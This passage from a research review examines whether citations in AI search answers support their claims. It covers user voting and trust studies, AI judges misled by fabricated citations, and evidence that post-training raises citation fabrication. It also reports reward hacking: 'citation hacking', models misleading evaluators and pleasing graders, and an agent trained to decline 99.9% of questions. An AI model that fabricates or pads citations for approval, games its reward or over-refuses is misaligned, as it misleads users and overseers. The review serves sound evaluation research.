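Here x is the normalised difference between the answers in some feature, such as the number of citations, and β is a coefficient estimated from the votes. For supporting citations, β is 0.29, so if two models are equally strong and A's answer is one unit ahead on this feature, A wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^−0.29) ≈ 0.57.

| Feature | Coefficient | Win probability when one unit ahead |
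|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Citations that support their claims | 0.29 | 57% |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | 57% |
| Citations that contradict their claims | not significant | – |

The last three rows come from a smaller analysis of about 800 conversations, roughly 100 for each of eight kinds of request. A language model split the answers into claim–citation pairs and judged whether each cited page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. The increase of seven percentage points for irrelevant citations corresponds to one unit on the normalised scale, which is not the same as one extra citation.

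Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users don't distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations, but they also describe their analysis as "purely correlational". Users preferred longer answers, which usually have more claims and so more citations of both kinds. The amount of searching may matter too. One of Perplexity's models won 63.9% of its comparisons when it could read a large amount of search material and 57.6% with a medium amount, and models that read more also cited more. The model strengths in the formula account for overall differences between models, but not for differences between questions. When a search goes well, the same model may write a better answer and attach more links.

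Errors in the labels could also make the two coefficients look more alike than they are. The irrelevant group included pages on a related subject and claims that went slightly beyond their source, so some of these citations gave partial support. An AI judge will also put some good citations in the wrong group, as the test by Leung, Lumer and colleagues showed. Users may still care about contradicting citations even though the effect was not significant, since a small effect is hard to detect if such citations are rare.

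The votes are noisy but not random. Three experts who judged 100 of the comparisons agreed with the user 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Users also seem to have responded to which sites an answer cited, or to something correlated with them. They slightly favoured answers that cited technology sites, community blogs and social media, and slightly disfavoured those that cited Wikipedia. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question, or too old if it is about current events.

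### Experiments that assign citations at random

An experimenter can avoid most of these problems by adding citations at random to finished answers, as Ding and colleagues did in an experiment published at the AAAI conference in 2025. Participants rated their trust in each of ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 10. Relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with no citations, and trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones.

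Those figures put random citations only about 0.13 points above no citations. The two estimates have standard errors of about 0.09 each, which are probably too small because the regression treated each person's ten ratings as independent. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for its best-known finding, that even random citations raise trust.

The 0.27-point penalty for random citations is also puzzling, and much of it may be a chance difference between the 87 people who saw random links and the 110 who saw relevant ones. Each citation appeared as a bare numeral, and participants had to move the mouse over it to see the web address. They did so for fewer than 10% of the cited answers. In the rest, random and relevant citations looked identical. If the whole penalty came from the answers people checked, trust in those answers would need to have fallen by about 2.7 points (0.268 / 0.098).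 But checked answers with random citations still averaged 7.55, close to the 7.73 for answers without citations. People's ratings of later answers also didn't fall after they had checked a random citation.

Combining the two groups is safer. Answers with citations averaged 8.14 out of 10 and answers without them 7.73, although most participants never found out where the links led. This supports the claim that the presence of citations raises trust, by about 0.4 points.

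Participants gave lower ratings to the answers whose citations they checked. Ding and colleagues had predicted this from a theory that people monitor what they don't trust. In that theory, doubt leads people to check citations, so the result doesn't show that checking makes them more doubtful.

*Human Trust in AI Search* reports a much larger experiment, with 4,927 US adults. Everyone read the same answers from Google's AI search to nine questions, such as whether gun control reduces crime. For 785 participants, the answers included clickable links. The links raised trust by 0.091 points on a seven-point scale, a small but statistically significant effect. They raised trust more among people without a college degree and people who didn't work in technology.

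For seven of the questions, the experimenters also made a version of the answer in which they replaced one link with a bad one. The replacement was a broken link in five answers and a link to an irrelevant page in the other two. This lowered trust by 0.021 points, which is not significantly different from zero. A bad link had no detectable effect even on the first question, where people spent the most time. Because only one link per answer was bad, the experiment tested a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that references raise trust even when they are "hallucinated, invalid or broken".

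Links to irrelevant pages are the closest match to unsupported citations, but their effect on trust is uncertain. The estimate is −0.009, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.14 to 0.12, which includes losses larger than the 0.091-point gain from having links. The experiment shows that people rarely react to a single bad link, but it doesn't show how they would react if every link in an answer were bad.

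### How often readers open the links

People check citations even less often when nobody is paying them to read an answer. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the web browsing of 900 US adults during March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a summary with cited sources at the top of the results page. People clicked on a cited source in about 1% of visits to these pages and on an ordinary search result in 8%. When there was no AI Overview, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits.

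The true click rate for cited sources may be somewhat higher. Chapekis and colleagues counted clicks only on the first three sources, and they reconstructed the pages by collecting the search results again in April, by which time some summaries may have changed. Many searches are also too trivial to be worth checking.

| Setting | What counted as checking | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday Google searches (Chapekis and colleagues) | Clicking on a cited source | about 1% of visits |
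| Paid participants rating answers to their own questions (Ding and colleagues) | Moving the mouse over a citation | 10% of answers |
| Students judging whether ChatGPT's answers were accurate (Ouyang and Narechania) | Moving the mouse over a reference | about 22% |
| The same students | Clicking on a reference | about 12% |

The studies used different units, so the rates are only roughly comparable, but people checked most often when their task was to judge accuracy. Even the students rarely checked, yet their average satisfaction with the answers was above 4 out of 5 for most of the nine systems. Ouyang and Narechania found that students often accepted answers without looking at the references, including answers from Qwen, whose references had scored lowest for accuracy.

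These habits make the Search Arena result easier to understand. A voter who doesn't open a link can judge it only by clues such as the website's name, and an irrelevant page on a well-known site has the same clues as a relevant one.

### Raters who know the subject

Specialists with access to the sources respond to citations differently. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed two collections of votes on answers to scientific questions. The larger has 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers and comes from *SciArena* (2025), a platform where researchers ask about the scientific literature and choose between two answers with citations. The other, ResearchQA, has 169 usable comparisons by a pool of 31 PhD-level annotators.

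Hou and colleagues measured both the number of citations and their diversity. Diversity is

−Σ p_i log₂ p_i,

where p_i is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. An answer that cites four sources once each has a diversity of 2. If it cites each of them twice, the number of citations doubles but the diversity is still 2. If all its citations go to one source, the diversity is 0.

The table shows how an answer's chance of winning changed, in percentage points, when it was one standard deviation further ahead on a given measure. The analysis held constant the other measures, the answer's length, and how much of its content was unique.

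| Measure | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity of sources | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| Number of citations | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| Mismatched references | not measured | −10.1 |

The specialists may have disliked padding rather than citations in general. Hou and colleagues held diversity constant, so their negative figures mostly describe answers that cite the same sources repeatedly. A link to a new source usually increases both the number of citations and their diversity, and the two effects work in opposite directions. The specialists' ratings therefore may not contradict Search Arena, where answers with more citations tended to get more votes.

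The result for mismatched references is also narrow. A mismatch is a citation number in the text with no entry in the reference list, or an entry that the text never cites, so a rater can spot one without opening a source. The specialists noticed this careless referencing, but the study didn't measure whether they noticed when real sources failed to support the claims. Like Search Arena, the study reports correlations.

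Even experts may sometimes reward padded citations. *OmniScientist* (2025) found that evaluators of literature reviews consistently preferred those with more citations, often over reviews that cited fewer but more important works. The paper calls this a "visual bias", but a review with more citations may also cover more of the field, which is a good reason to prefer it.

Hou and colleagues recommend giving raters clear rules for judging citations and tools that display the relevant passages from each source. Displaying the passages would remove the main obstacle, the effort of opening a page and finding the right sentence. This is plausible, but neither their study nor the trust experiments compared raters who saw such excerpts with raters who didn't.

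### Fake references and AI judges

Many AI judges cannot open the links cited in the answers they judge. Researchers call a judge's tendency to favour answers that seem to have expert backing "authority bias". In an early test, *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) had a language model invent a book to cite for a given sentence, with an author, a year and a page number.

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer judges on 500 pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, to questions from TruthfulQA, a collection built around common misconceptions. Another model added fabricated citations, the names of institutions and scholarly jargon to the wrong answer and left the right one plain. In a separate test, also with TruthfulQA questions, the wrong answer sounded confident and the right one hesitant. The table shows how often each judge chose the right answer.

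| Judge | Fake citations | Fake citations, with a warning | Confident wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 99.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 92.8% |

With fake citations, Gemma did no better than chance. The high scores in the last column suggest that the judges could usually identify the right answer, so lack of knowledge can't explain most of their mistakes. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the citations from that of the institutions and the jargon, since the wrong answers had all three.

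Warning the judges about authority bias before they compared the answers helped all three, but perhaps only by making them distrust citations in general. The answer with citations was always the wrong one, so a judge that distrusted every citation would have scored 100%. To rule this out, the test would need to include pairs in which the right answer has genuine citations.

Yin and colleagues also asked each judge to review its first decision for bias. Claude corrected only 28 of its 106 mistakes this way, compared with 62 when it had the warning. In its review, it usually recognised that the citation was fabricated and the claim false, but still concluded that its decision had been unbiased.

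Adding references doesn't always raise a judge's scores. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) tested adding genuine references from reputable sources on the general subject of each question to a model's answers. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, did not give higher scores, and in many cases it called the references "unnecessary" and gave that as a reason for a lower score. References matched more closely to an answer by GPT-4 also failed to raise scores. Perhaps references are more persuasive when they are part of the argument, as in Yin and colleagues' wrong answers, than when they are added to a finished text.

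Hou and colleagues tested what AI judges notice about a reference list by having four open models compare the ResearchQA answers without access to the sources. They altered the list in one of the two answers and left its text unchanged. Replacing the years with wrong ones or shuffling the words in the titles made the judges 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points less likely to choose that answer. Swapping the web addresses, so that titles no longer matched their links, would most mislead a reader who clicked. But it reduced the judges' likelihood of choosing the answer by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, and the effect was significant for just two of the judges.

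The judges also penalised incorrect past years more than future years, though a future date is an obvious error. They clearly responded to how the list looked, but it is much less clear that they judged whether the references were valid.

One of the four judges, Skywork-Critic, was trained as a reward model, which scores answers to guide the training of other models. On the SciArena questions, it was 12.8 percentage points less likely to choose an answer for each standard deviation more citations the answer had, with diversity held constant. So reward models don't all favour heavy citation, but a simpler preference model that Naboulsi built on surface features favoured the output of trained assistants almost entirely because that output contained more citations.

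Hou and colleagues suggest letting AI judges open the cited documents. Audits of citation support already do this, but a judge comparing two long reports might have to read dozens of pages for every vote. It would also have to lower a report's score for the unsupported citations it found, and current judges often fail to do this for other errors. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), the best of 14 judges scored a sound report above a copy with a planted flaw only 47.5% of the time, counting ties as failures.

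## Whether training teaches models to cite for approval

Developers train models on the choices of people and AI judges, many of whom seem to reward citations they haven't checked. Training could therefore teach models to cite for appearance, without anyone intending it. The argument runs as follows:

1. Raters tend to prefer answers with more visible citations.
2. They rarely open the links, so their choices depend little on whether the sources support the claims.
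3. Training makes a model do more of whatever its raters prefer.
4. The model therefore learns to attach citations whether or not they support its claims.

The votes in Search Arena and the low click rates support the claims about ordinary raters, although specialists who judged scientific answers disliked repeated citations of the same source. Training almost certainly strengthens what it rewards, sometimes to an extreme. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave a search agent 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for saying that it didn't have enough information. When they trained the agent this way without first showing it any worked examples, it learned to decline 99.9% of questions.

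Naboulsi cites a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, who found that models trained on human feedback learned to mislead evaluators without being trained to. In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks they knew it could cheat on. Its misbehaviour spread well beyond those tasks, and it showed signs of trying to please the grader in 27% of episodes. These results make it plausible that training teaches models to cite for approval, but they don't show that it does.

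### Early systems showed raters the evidence

Two early search-augmented systems avoided part of the problem by showing raters the evidence, so checking took little effort. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) copied passages from the web pages it read and referred to them in its answers, and DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) attached word-for-word quotations.

A rater who sees only the quoted passages can't tell what the model left out. OpenAI's researchers warned that their method gave WebGPT an incentive to pick sources that raters would find convincing, even if those sources didn't reflect the evidence fairly. Picking sources this way would produce the citation bias that Greenberg found in medicine.

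### Comparing models before and after training

Naboulsi tested whether post-training, all the training after a model has learned to predict text, makes models fabricate citations. Naboulsi preregistered the study, recording the predictions and main analyses before any model answered a question. The models had no search tool.

The 900 questions covered US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. In each field, 100 questions called for a well-known work, 100 for a real but rarely cited one, and 100 for something that doesn't exist, so any source named for that last group would be invented.

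The main analysis used three families of open models: Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters, Tülu 3 with 70 billion, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. Their developers had released a version from each of four stages:

- the base model, which has only learned to predict text;
- the model after supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates example answers;
- the model after preference training;
- the final release, which for the Tülu models came after reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards.

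Each of the twelve versions answered every question under four prompts. The first contained only the question, and the second also asked for at least two academic citations. The third asked for an equally long answer without mentioning sources. The fourth said that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation. Naboulsi counted a response as fabricating if it contained at least one fake citation, and as honest if it contained no citations.

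| Models | Question only | Citations requested | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

The percentages are estimates from a statistical model that adjusts for differences among questions and among models. The raw figures follow the same pattern, falling from 15.8% to 2.5% for base models and rising from 39.5% to 68.9% for post-trained ones. Asking post-trained models for a longer answer raised fabrication to only about 45%, so length doesn't explain most of the increase.

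The size of the effect depends on a correction for fake citations that the databases had wrongly confirmed. Naboulsi had the AI judge re-examine 6,852 confirmed citations, and it classified 27% as fabricated. Without this correction, the rate in post-trained models rises from 31.7% to 57.2%. The judge's errors make the exact rates uncertain, but the increase is large with or without the correction.

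Naboulsi later added three more models, including the base version of Qwen2.5-72B. Post-trained models still fabricated more when the prompt asked for citations, and the increase was about as large as before (from 35.2% to 74.9%). The new base model also fabricated more, with its raw rate rising from 47.8% to 71.7%, and the cause is unknown. A request for citations therefore does not always reduce fabrication in base models.

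### Fabrication or obedience?

The original base models hardly cited anything, so their low rates aren't evidence that they were careful. Only 5.3% of responses from OLMo's base version contained a citation, compared with 76.3% for its final release. Base models are poor at following instructions, and the original three mostly stopped citing when the prompt asked for citations.

Post-trained models follow instructions, which could also explain the main result. When asked for a citation, such a model will produce something that resembles one even if it can't look anything up. Instructions also strongly affected citing in another part of the experiment. When the prompt said that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation, 32% of responses contained at least one citation, compared with 68% for the question alone. Naboulsi acknowledges that the study can't distinguish obedience from a learned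 habit of citing for reward.

The two explanations also overlap, because models learn to follow instructions partly from raters who reward answers that do what the user asked. If those raters don't check whether the two requested citations exist, a model can satisfy the raters with invented ones. Telling the explanations apart would require changing what the raters reward.

The scoring rule also exaggerates the effect. Base models supplied only about 5% of all the citations, so the post-trained models must have gone from roughly one citation per response to nearly two when the prompt asked for them. Suppose that a response with one citation has a 34% chance of containing a fake. If each citation fails independently, a response with two has a chance of

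1 − 0.66² ≈ 56%.

More than half of the rise from 34% to 74% could therefore come from writing more citations of the same quality. Naboulsi tested this by holding the number of citations constant. In the larger set of models, the request multiplied the odds of fabrication 6.75 times as much in post-trained models as in base models before this adjustment, and 2.28 times as much after it. The adjustment can't cleanly separate the effect of citation count from the rest, because the request itself causes the extra citations.

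### When the change happens

The four stages show when during training the models began to cite and fabricate more.

| Citations per response | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.89 | 1.37 | 1.41 |
| Tülu 3, 70 billion | 0.24 | 0.91 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| OLMo 2, 13 billion | 0.09 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 1.31 |

Fabrication followed a similar pattern. Compared with the base models, the odds that a response contained a fake citation were 10 times as high after supervised fine-tuning, and 17 times as high both after preference training and in the final release.

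Most of the rise came before preference training, when the models were only imitating examples, which counts against the simplest form of the hypothesis. Approval could still have played an indirect part if whoever chose the examples liked answers with citations, but the study has no evidence about that choice.

Preference training increased the number of citations per response by 53% to 75%. We would expect this if the preferred answers in the training data tended to cite more, but those answers may also just have been longer. Naboulsi observed the finished models, not the preferences used to train them, so this result is consistent with the hypothesis but doesn't test it.

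The main prediction about the training stages failed. Naboulsi expected fabrication to rise most on questions about obscure but real works, where a model is unlikely to remember the source and most likely to invent one. Fabrication on these questions rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in the final releases, but the odds rose about as steeply for well-known works. The increase in odds for obscure works was 1.09 times the increase for well-known ones, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.98 to 1.21. With only twelve versions, the study had a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Adding three models raised that chance to 83%, and the ratio fell to 0.93, slightly opposite to the prediction.

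So models probably don't learn to fabricate citations mainly where real sources are hard to recall. The failed prediction is weaker evidence against the broader hypothesis, because a rater who never checks citations will reward a fake one on any question.

### A judge that counts citations

Naboulsi also built a simple preference model based on only four features of an answer: the number of citations, their formatting, and how plausible the author names and publication venues looked. Naboulsi trained it on Tülu's answers, then used it to compare answers from OLMo's base version and final release. It picked the final release in 86% of 3,600 pairs.

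The number of citations explained nearly all of this preference. Among the 904 pairs with equal numbers of citations, the preference fell to 52%, with 856 ties. Plausible names and tidy formatting made almost no difference.

The 86% figure is weaker evidence about real raters than it seems, because Naboulsi describes no human ratings in the training data, which were half base-model answers and half post-trained answers. The preference model seems to have learned to recognise post-trained output, which is easy when one of the two groups hardly ever cites. The result does show that a reward based on counting citations would favour the models that fabricate more, but not that companies use such a reward. At least one real reward model, Skywork-Critic, gave scientific answers lower scores for extra citations.

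### Does the model have the information to do better?

If a model's internal state differs between real and fabricated citations, training might be able to use that difference. Naboulsi used probes to look for it in the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model.

A probe trained on the model's citations separated real from fabricated ones on new questions with an AUROC of 0.89. A rough measure of each question's difficulty scored only 0.52, so the probe wasn't just detecting hard questions. But a probe trained on ordinary true and false statements scored 0.43 on citations, indistinguishable from chance.

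The internal states therefore contain information about which citations are fake, but this doesn't show that the model knows they are fake or chooses to present them anyway. Naboulsi explicitly rules out that reading. The experiment also covered only a compressed copy of one small model.

### Real sources that don't support the claim

The study lacks the part most relevant to search agents. Naboulsi had planned to count real works cited for claims they don't support, and considered these better evidence of reward hacking than fabricated works. A model that names a real work can recall at least some of the literature, so ignorance is a less likely explanation for the bad citation.

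The AI judge never assigned this category. The true rate is unlikely to be zero, because audits of search-augmented models find unsupported claims in every system they test. The study measured only whether the cited works existed, and a search agent can nearly always cite a page that exists. Its results therefore can't establish that training teaches search agents to cite real pages that don't support their claims. The study also didn't cover the closed models behind the most popular assistants.

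### Search agents trained for correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan tested whether rewarding a model for correct answers also affects its citations. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three search agents that other researchers had built from it by reinforcement learning: Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. Training rewarded all three for correct final answers, and it also rewarded R-Search for steps in its search.

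Each model received the same five passages and the same prompt. The table shows how often a model moved its citation to a passage it had not cited after the researchers added four words from its answer to that passage (lower is better).

| Question set | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
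| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

No agent was detectably better than the original model. R-Search was worse on all four sets, but the difference was significant only on RAGTruth, where it was 3.0 percentage points. That difference was not significant when the researchers planted the words in unrelated passages, or when they counted a citation anywhere in the answer.

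Khan and Bhuyan's experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 7 points. The original model's rate on Natural Questions was 14.0%, so a training method that cut it by a third could easily have gone undetected. On RAGTruth, where the rate was 2.9%, an improvement of 7 points was impossible. The experiment rules out a large improvement on the Wikipedia-based questions, but not a modest one.

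Khan and Bhuyan also tested the agents in unfamiliar conditions. They switched off the agents' search tools to give every model the same evidence, but the agents had learned to search repeatedly and answer in another format. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. An agent that chooses its own pages might cite differently. The study also had no comparison model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning, so the small decline in R-Search could have come from the data.

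Citations didn't improve because an agent that gives the right answer but cites the wrong passage still receives the full reward. Similarly, the last stage of training for the Tülu models used checkable rewards and barely changed the number of citations. These results don't test whether approval teaches decorative citation, because the reward didn't depend on anyone's approval of the citations. They do show that training a model to give better answers doesn't necessarily improve its citations.

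### Rewarding citations that support their claims

Developers can instead include the citations in the reward. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, did this for an open research agent with 8 billion parameters. Its main reward came from AI judges that scored each report against a list of criteria. A separate citation reward was

citation reward = 0.6 × average claim score + 0.4 × share of cited sources that exist.

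A source exists if the agent really retrieved it. The score for each claim is

claim score = 2rp / (r + p).

Here r is 1 if the cited text fully supports the claim, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. The value of p is 1 if the cited text is relevant and 0 if it isn't. For a claim with no citation, p is 1, and r is 1 if the claim doesn't need a citation and 0 if it does. If r and p are both 0, the claim scores 0.

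We can calculate the citation reward for the three earlier sentences about Euro 2024. The sentence giving the score of the final has a citation that fully supports it, so it gets 1. The sentence comparing Spain's and Germany's titles cites only a page about Spain, so it has partial support and gets 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 ≈ 0.67. The sentence about Berlin has no citation and gets 0. The average is 0.56 and both cited pages exist, so the citation reward is 0.6 × 0.56 + 0.4 ≈ 0.73.

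| Version of the answer | Citation reward |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.73 |
| Add a page that supports the sentence about Berlin | 0.93 |
| Add a page about Berlin that doesn't support the sentence | 0.73 |
| Add an off-topic page to the sentence about the score | 0.73 |
| Add an invented source to the sentence about Berlin | 0.60 |
| Keep only one citation, to a retrieved page that supports nothing | 0.40 |
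| Remove all citations | 0 |

The reward strongly favours real support and penalises invented sources, but it leaves some room for decorative citations. A useless link to a retrieved page does not lower the reward. The judge reads all the sources for a claim together, so the off-topic page in the fourth row does not lower it either, provided the judge still finds the combined text relevant. An answer earns 0.40 for a single real link that supports none of its claims, and a separate formatting reward gives credit for including at least one citation.

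Even so, the agent's citations improved a great deal. Shao and colleagues measured them on a benchmark of questions about scientific literature.

| Version | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with the same search tools | 53.7% | 40.3% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 65.3% | 51.6% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90.5% | 71.6% |

An OpenAI model judged DR Tulu's citations during training, but a Google model judged the benchmark, so the agent wasn't just learning the quirks of one judge. For comparison, OpenAI's deep research agent scored 77.4% for precision and 43.1% for recall. DR Tulu's citations may be easier to verify because they point to short excerpts, while OpenAI's agent links to whole pages.

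Some of DR Tulu's citations still look decorative. In one published example, the agent recommends laboratory experiments on a gene variant and adds that "variant catalogs emphasize the need for functional characterization". It cites a web page entitled "Total 90 pathogenic variants reported for Spinocerebellar ataxia type 6", a title that suggests a plain list. When only a source's title was available, the judge for these genetics questions had instructions to accept the source if the title suggested it was relevant, so it will pass some citations that only look right.

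### Penalties for citing too much

Zhang and colleagues use the term "citation hacking" for citing every retrieved page to raise the score, and they added a penalty for it. In their method, an AI judge scores how much of the necessary evidence the citations cover and how many of them are irrelevant. The training signal for each attempt is

2 × answer score + 3 × coverage − 1 × redundancy,

after rescaling each of the three scores so that, across 16 attempts at the same question, it has an average of 0 and the same spread.

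Citing an irrelevant page lowers the signal, but coverage has three times the weight, so an agent unsure whether it needs a page will often do better to cite it. The rescaling also makes the penalty relative, so if all 16 attempts are equally padded, none of them loses anything. Zhang and colleagues mainly report how often the agent answered correctly or declined, so their main results don't show how well the penalty worked.

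Shao and colleagues dealt with such tricks differently. During training, a language model compared several of the agent's answers to each question and wrote new criteria, some of which penalised undesirable behaviour. It could catch an agent copying retrieved text word for word to raise citation precision, for example. This approach can respond to problems that nobody anticipated, but only if the language model detects them.

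Citation quality is usually a small part of the total reward. *DEEPRUBRIC*, which follows DR Tulu's approach, gives it a weight of 0.2, the same as correct formatting, and gives the report's content 0.5, so a report with better content and worse citations can easily earn a higher reward.

All these rewards measure support or relevance, not whether the agent used the source. If an agent writes a claim from memory and then finds a retrieved passage that agrees, it earns the same reward as one that took the claim from the passage. This training could therefore make post-rationalised citations more accurate without making them less common. SelfCite's reward comes closer to measuring use, but SelfCite changes only the citations.

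Khan and Bhuyan propose using their planting test during training to penalise a model whenever its citation follows the planted words. They haven't tried it, and a model can pass that test while still answering from memory.

### Turning the reward off

The most direct evidence that a reward affects citations comes from the training of DR Tulu. Shao and colleagues turned off its citation reward after 650 of 4,000 training steps, because the reward no longer seemed necessary and the judging was slow. They turned it back on at step 3,350 because the agent's citation performance had dropped. Removing the reward apparently made the agent's citations worse, although this was a single run in which other things were changing too.

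Shao and colleagues found no such decline in a controlled comparison over a shorter period. They made two copies of the agent at step 650 and trained one with the citation reward and one without it until step 1,300. On the scientific benchmark, whose score includes citation quality, the copies scored 86.4 and 86.7. However, both had already trained with the citation reward for 650 steps, and the overall score could hide a small change in the citations.

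Both comparisons concern a reward for citations that a judge had checked against their sources. To test the hypothesis about approval, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models, some on ratings from people who check the sources and others on ratings from people who don't, and none of these studies did that.

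## Designing an evaluation of citation faithfulness

Audits of AI answers measure whether the cited pages support the claims, and editing tests measure whether the agent used those pages, but the two rarely examine the same citations. The protocol proposed here combines an audit of ordinary answers with a test that edits the cited pages, then adds an experiment on the effect of training. Most of these parts come from existing studies, but nobody has run them together.

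### A codebook for AI answers

The codebook adapts the categories from the scientific audits and adds two that those audits didn't measure. All the examples concern Porter and Jick's letter on addiction among hospital patients.

| Code | Counterpart in science | Example in an AI answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent source | Fabricated reference | Cites an invented follow-up paper by Porter and Jick |
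| Major error | Major error | Cites the letter for the claim that opioids relieve chronic back pain |
| Minor error | Minor error | Says that 39,946 patients received narcotics (the number of records examined, not the 11,882 who received them) |
| Lost qualification | Overgeneralisation, usually counted as minor | Says that addiction is rare in patients treated with opioids, without mentioning the hospital |
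| Secondary source | Secondary error | Reports the finding accurately but cites a review that mentions the letter |
| Missing citation | Not measured | Reports the finding with no citation |
| Supported but unused | Not observable | Reports the finding accurately and cites the letter, but wrote it from memory |

Raters can assign every code by reading, except "supported but unused", which requires an experiment.

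Lost qualifications, where the answer leaves out a condition that the source states, need their own code. They caused most of the harm in the letter's case, and counting them among minor errors would hide them. Raters also agree poorly on which errors are minor, and may find it easier to agree on whether a condition is missing.

Raters should record every error they find in a pair. Baethge and Jergas found five audits that had done this, and the wrong quotations in them averaged 1.15 errors each. Recording only one error per quotation would therefore miss about one error in eight.

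The auditor then reports two rates. The strict rate counts nonexistent sources, major errors, minor errors and lost qualifications. The lenient rate counts only nonexistent sources and major errors. The auditor reports citations to secondary sources separately, since the cited page does contain the claim. Publishing both rates lets readers compare the results with audits that treated partial support differently.

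### Questions, stored pages and raters

Each question should have several possible sources. Khan and Bhuyan found that for 186 of their 499 Natural Questions items, all five retrieved passages came from the same document, which left the model almost no choice about what to cite. Some questions should concern events after the model's training cutoff, because the model can't answer those from memory. The auditor should finalize the list of questions before any model sees it. Naboulsi did this by publishing a hash of the list, a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change.

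The auditor draws four claim–citation pairs at random from each answer, because if every pair were checked, a few very long reports would take up most of the auditor's time. The auditor must then give pairs from longer answers more weight when estimating the share of all citations that are wrong.

For each citation, the auditor stores the text the model received, which may be only a search excerpt, and the full page as it stood at the time. Raters judge the claim against both. If only the full page supports the claim, the model can't have taken the claim from that page in that run, so the auditor can also identify some unused citations without a separate test. With closed products, the auditor can usually save only the full page. The auditor groups pages that nobody can open separately and reports the results with and without them.

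Two raters first practise on other examples, as the annotators for *Who is the Agent to Blame?* did. They then label each pair without knowing which system wrote it, what the other rater chose or what an AI judge decided. A third rater settles disagreements. When a source supports a claim, the raters also mark the supporting passage so that the editing test can remove it. The auditor reports kappa separately for each code.

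The results should include two rates. The citation rate is the share of all citations that support their claims. The claim rate, or citation recall, is the share of claims needing a source that are fully supported by their citations. Suppose 360 claims have 400 citations between them, and another 60 claims need a source but have none. If 338 citations support their claims, the citation rate is 338 / 400, or 84.5%. If 304 claims have full support, the claim rate is 304 / 420, or 72.4%. Only the claim rate penalises a model for leaving doubtful claims uncited.

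### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Large audits need AI judges, whose errors distort the result. Suppose a judge checks 400 pairs, four from each of 100 answers, and labels 20% unsupported. It catches 85% of the unsupported pairs (a sensitivity of 0.85) and accepts 92% of the supported ones (a specificity of 0.92). The 20% therefore includes both unsupported pairs that the judge caught and supported pairs that it wrongly flagged, as the judged rate did in the automated checks of scientific citations.

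In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a way to recover the true rate. Medical researchers use their formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to AI judges:

true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.20 + 0.92 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.92 − 1)

= 0.12 / 0.77 ≈ 15.6%.

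The uncertainty depends partly on how alike the pairs from one answer are. A model that misreads a page may cite it wrongly several times, so four pairs from the same answer tell the auditor less than four from different answers. The intra-answer correlation measures this, from 0 if the pairs are unrelated to 1 if they are always all right or all wrong together. With a correlation of 0.2, the variance grows by a factor of

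1 + (4 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.6,

so the 400 pairs are worth only 250 independent ones. The standard error of the judged rate is √(0.20 × 0.80 / 250) ≈ 0.025, and dividing by 0.77 gives 0.033 for the corrected rate. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 9% to 22%.

This interval is calculated as if the judge's accuracy were known, but auditors have to estimate it by comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2025) gives a formula that includes this uncertainty. If the accuracy figures came from 100 supported and 100 unsupported pairs, a simplified version of the formula widens the interval to about 7% to 24%. Nearly all of the widening comes from uncertainty in the specificity, because most pairs are supported and a small error in the false-alarm rate affects all of them. For a total of 200 labels, the best split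 here is about 160 supported pairs and 40 unsupported ones. A random sample would contain about 169 and 31, which is nearly as good.

Auditors can also calculate the interval by simulation. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this for an AI judge that compared reviews of 82 scientific papers. The same procedure for citations would be:

1. Draw 100 answers at random from the 100 in the audit, allowing repeats, and keep all the pairs in each.
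2. Calculate the judged rate for this new set.
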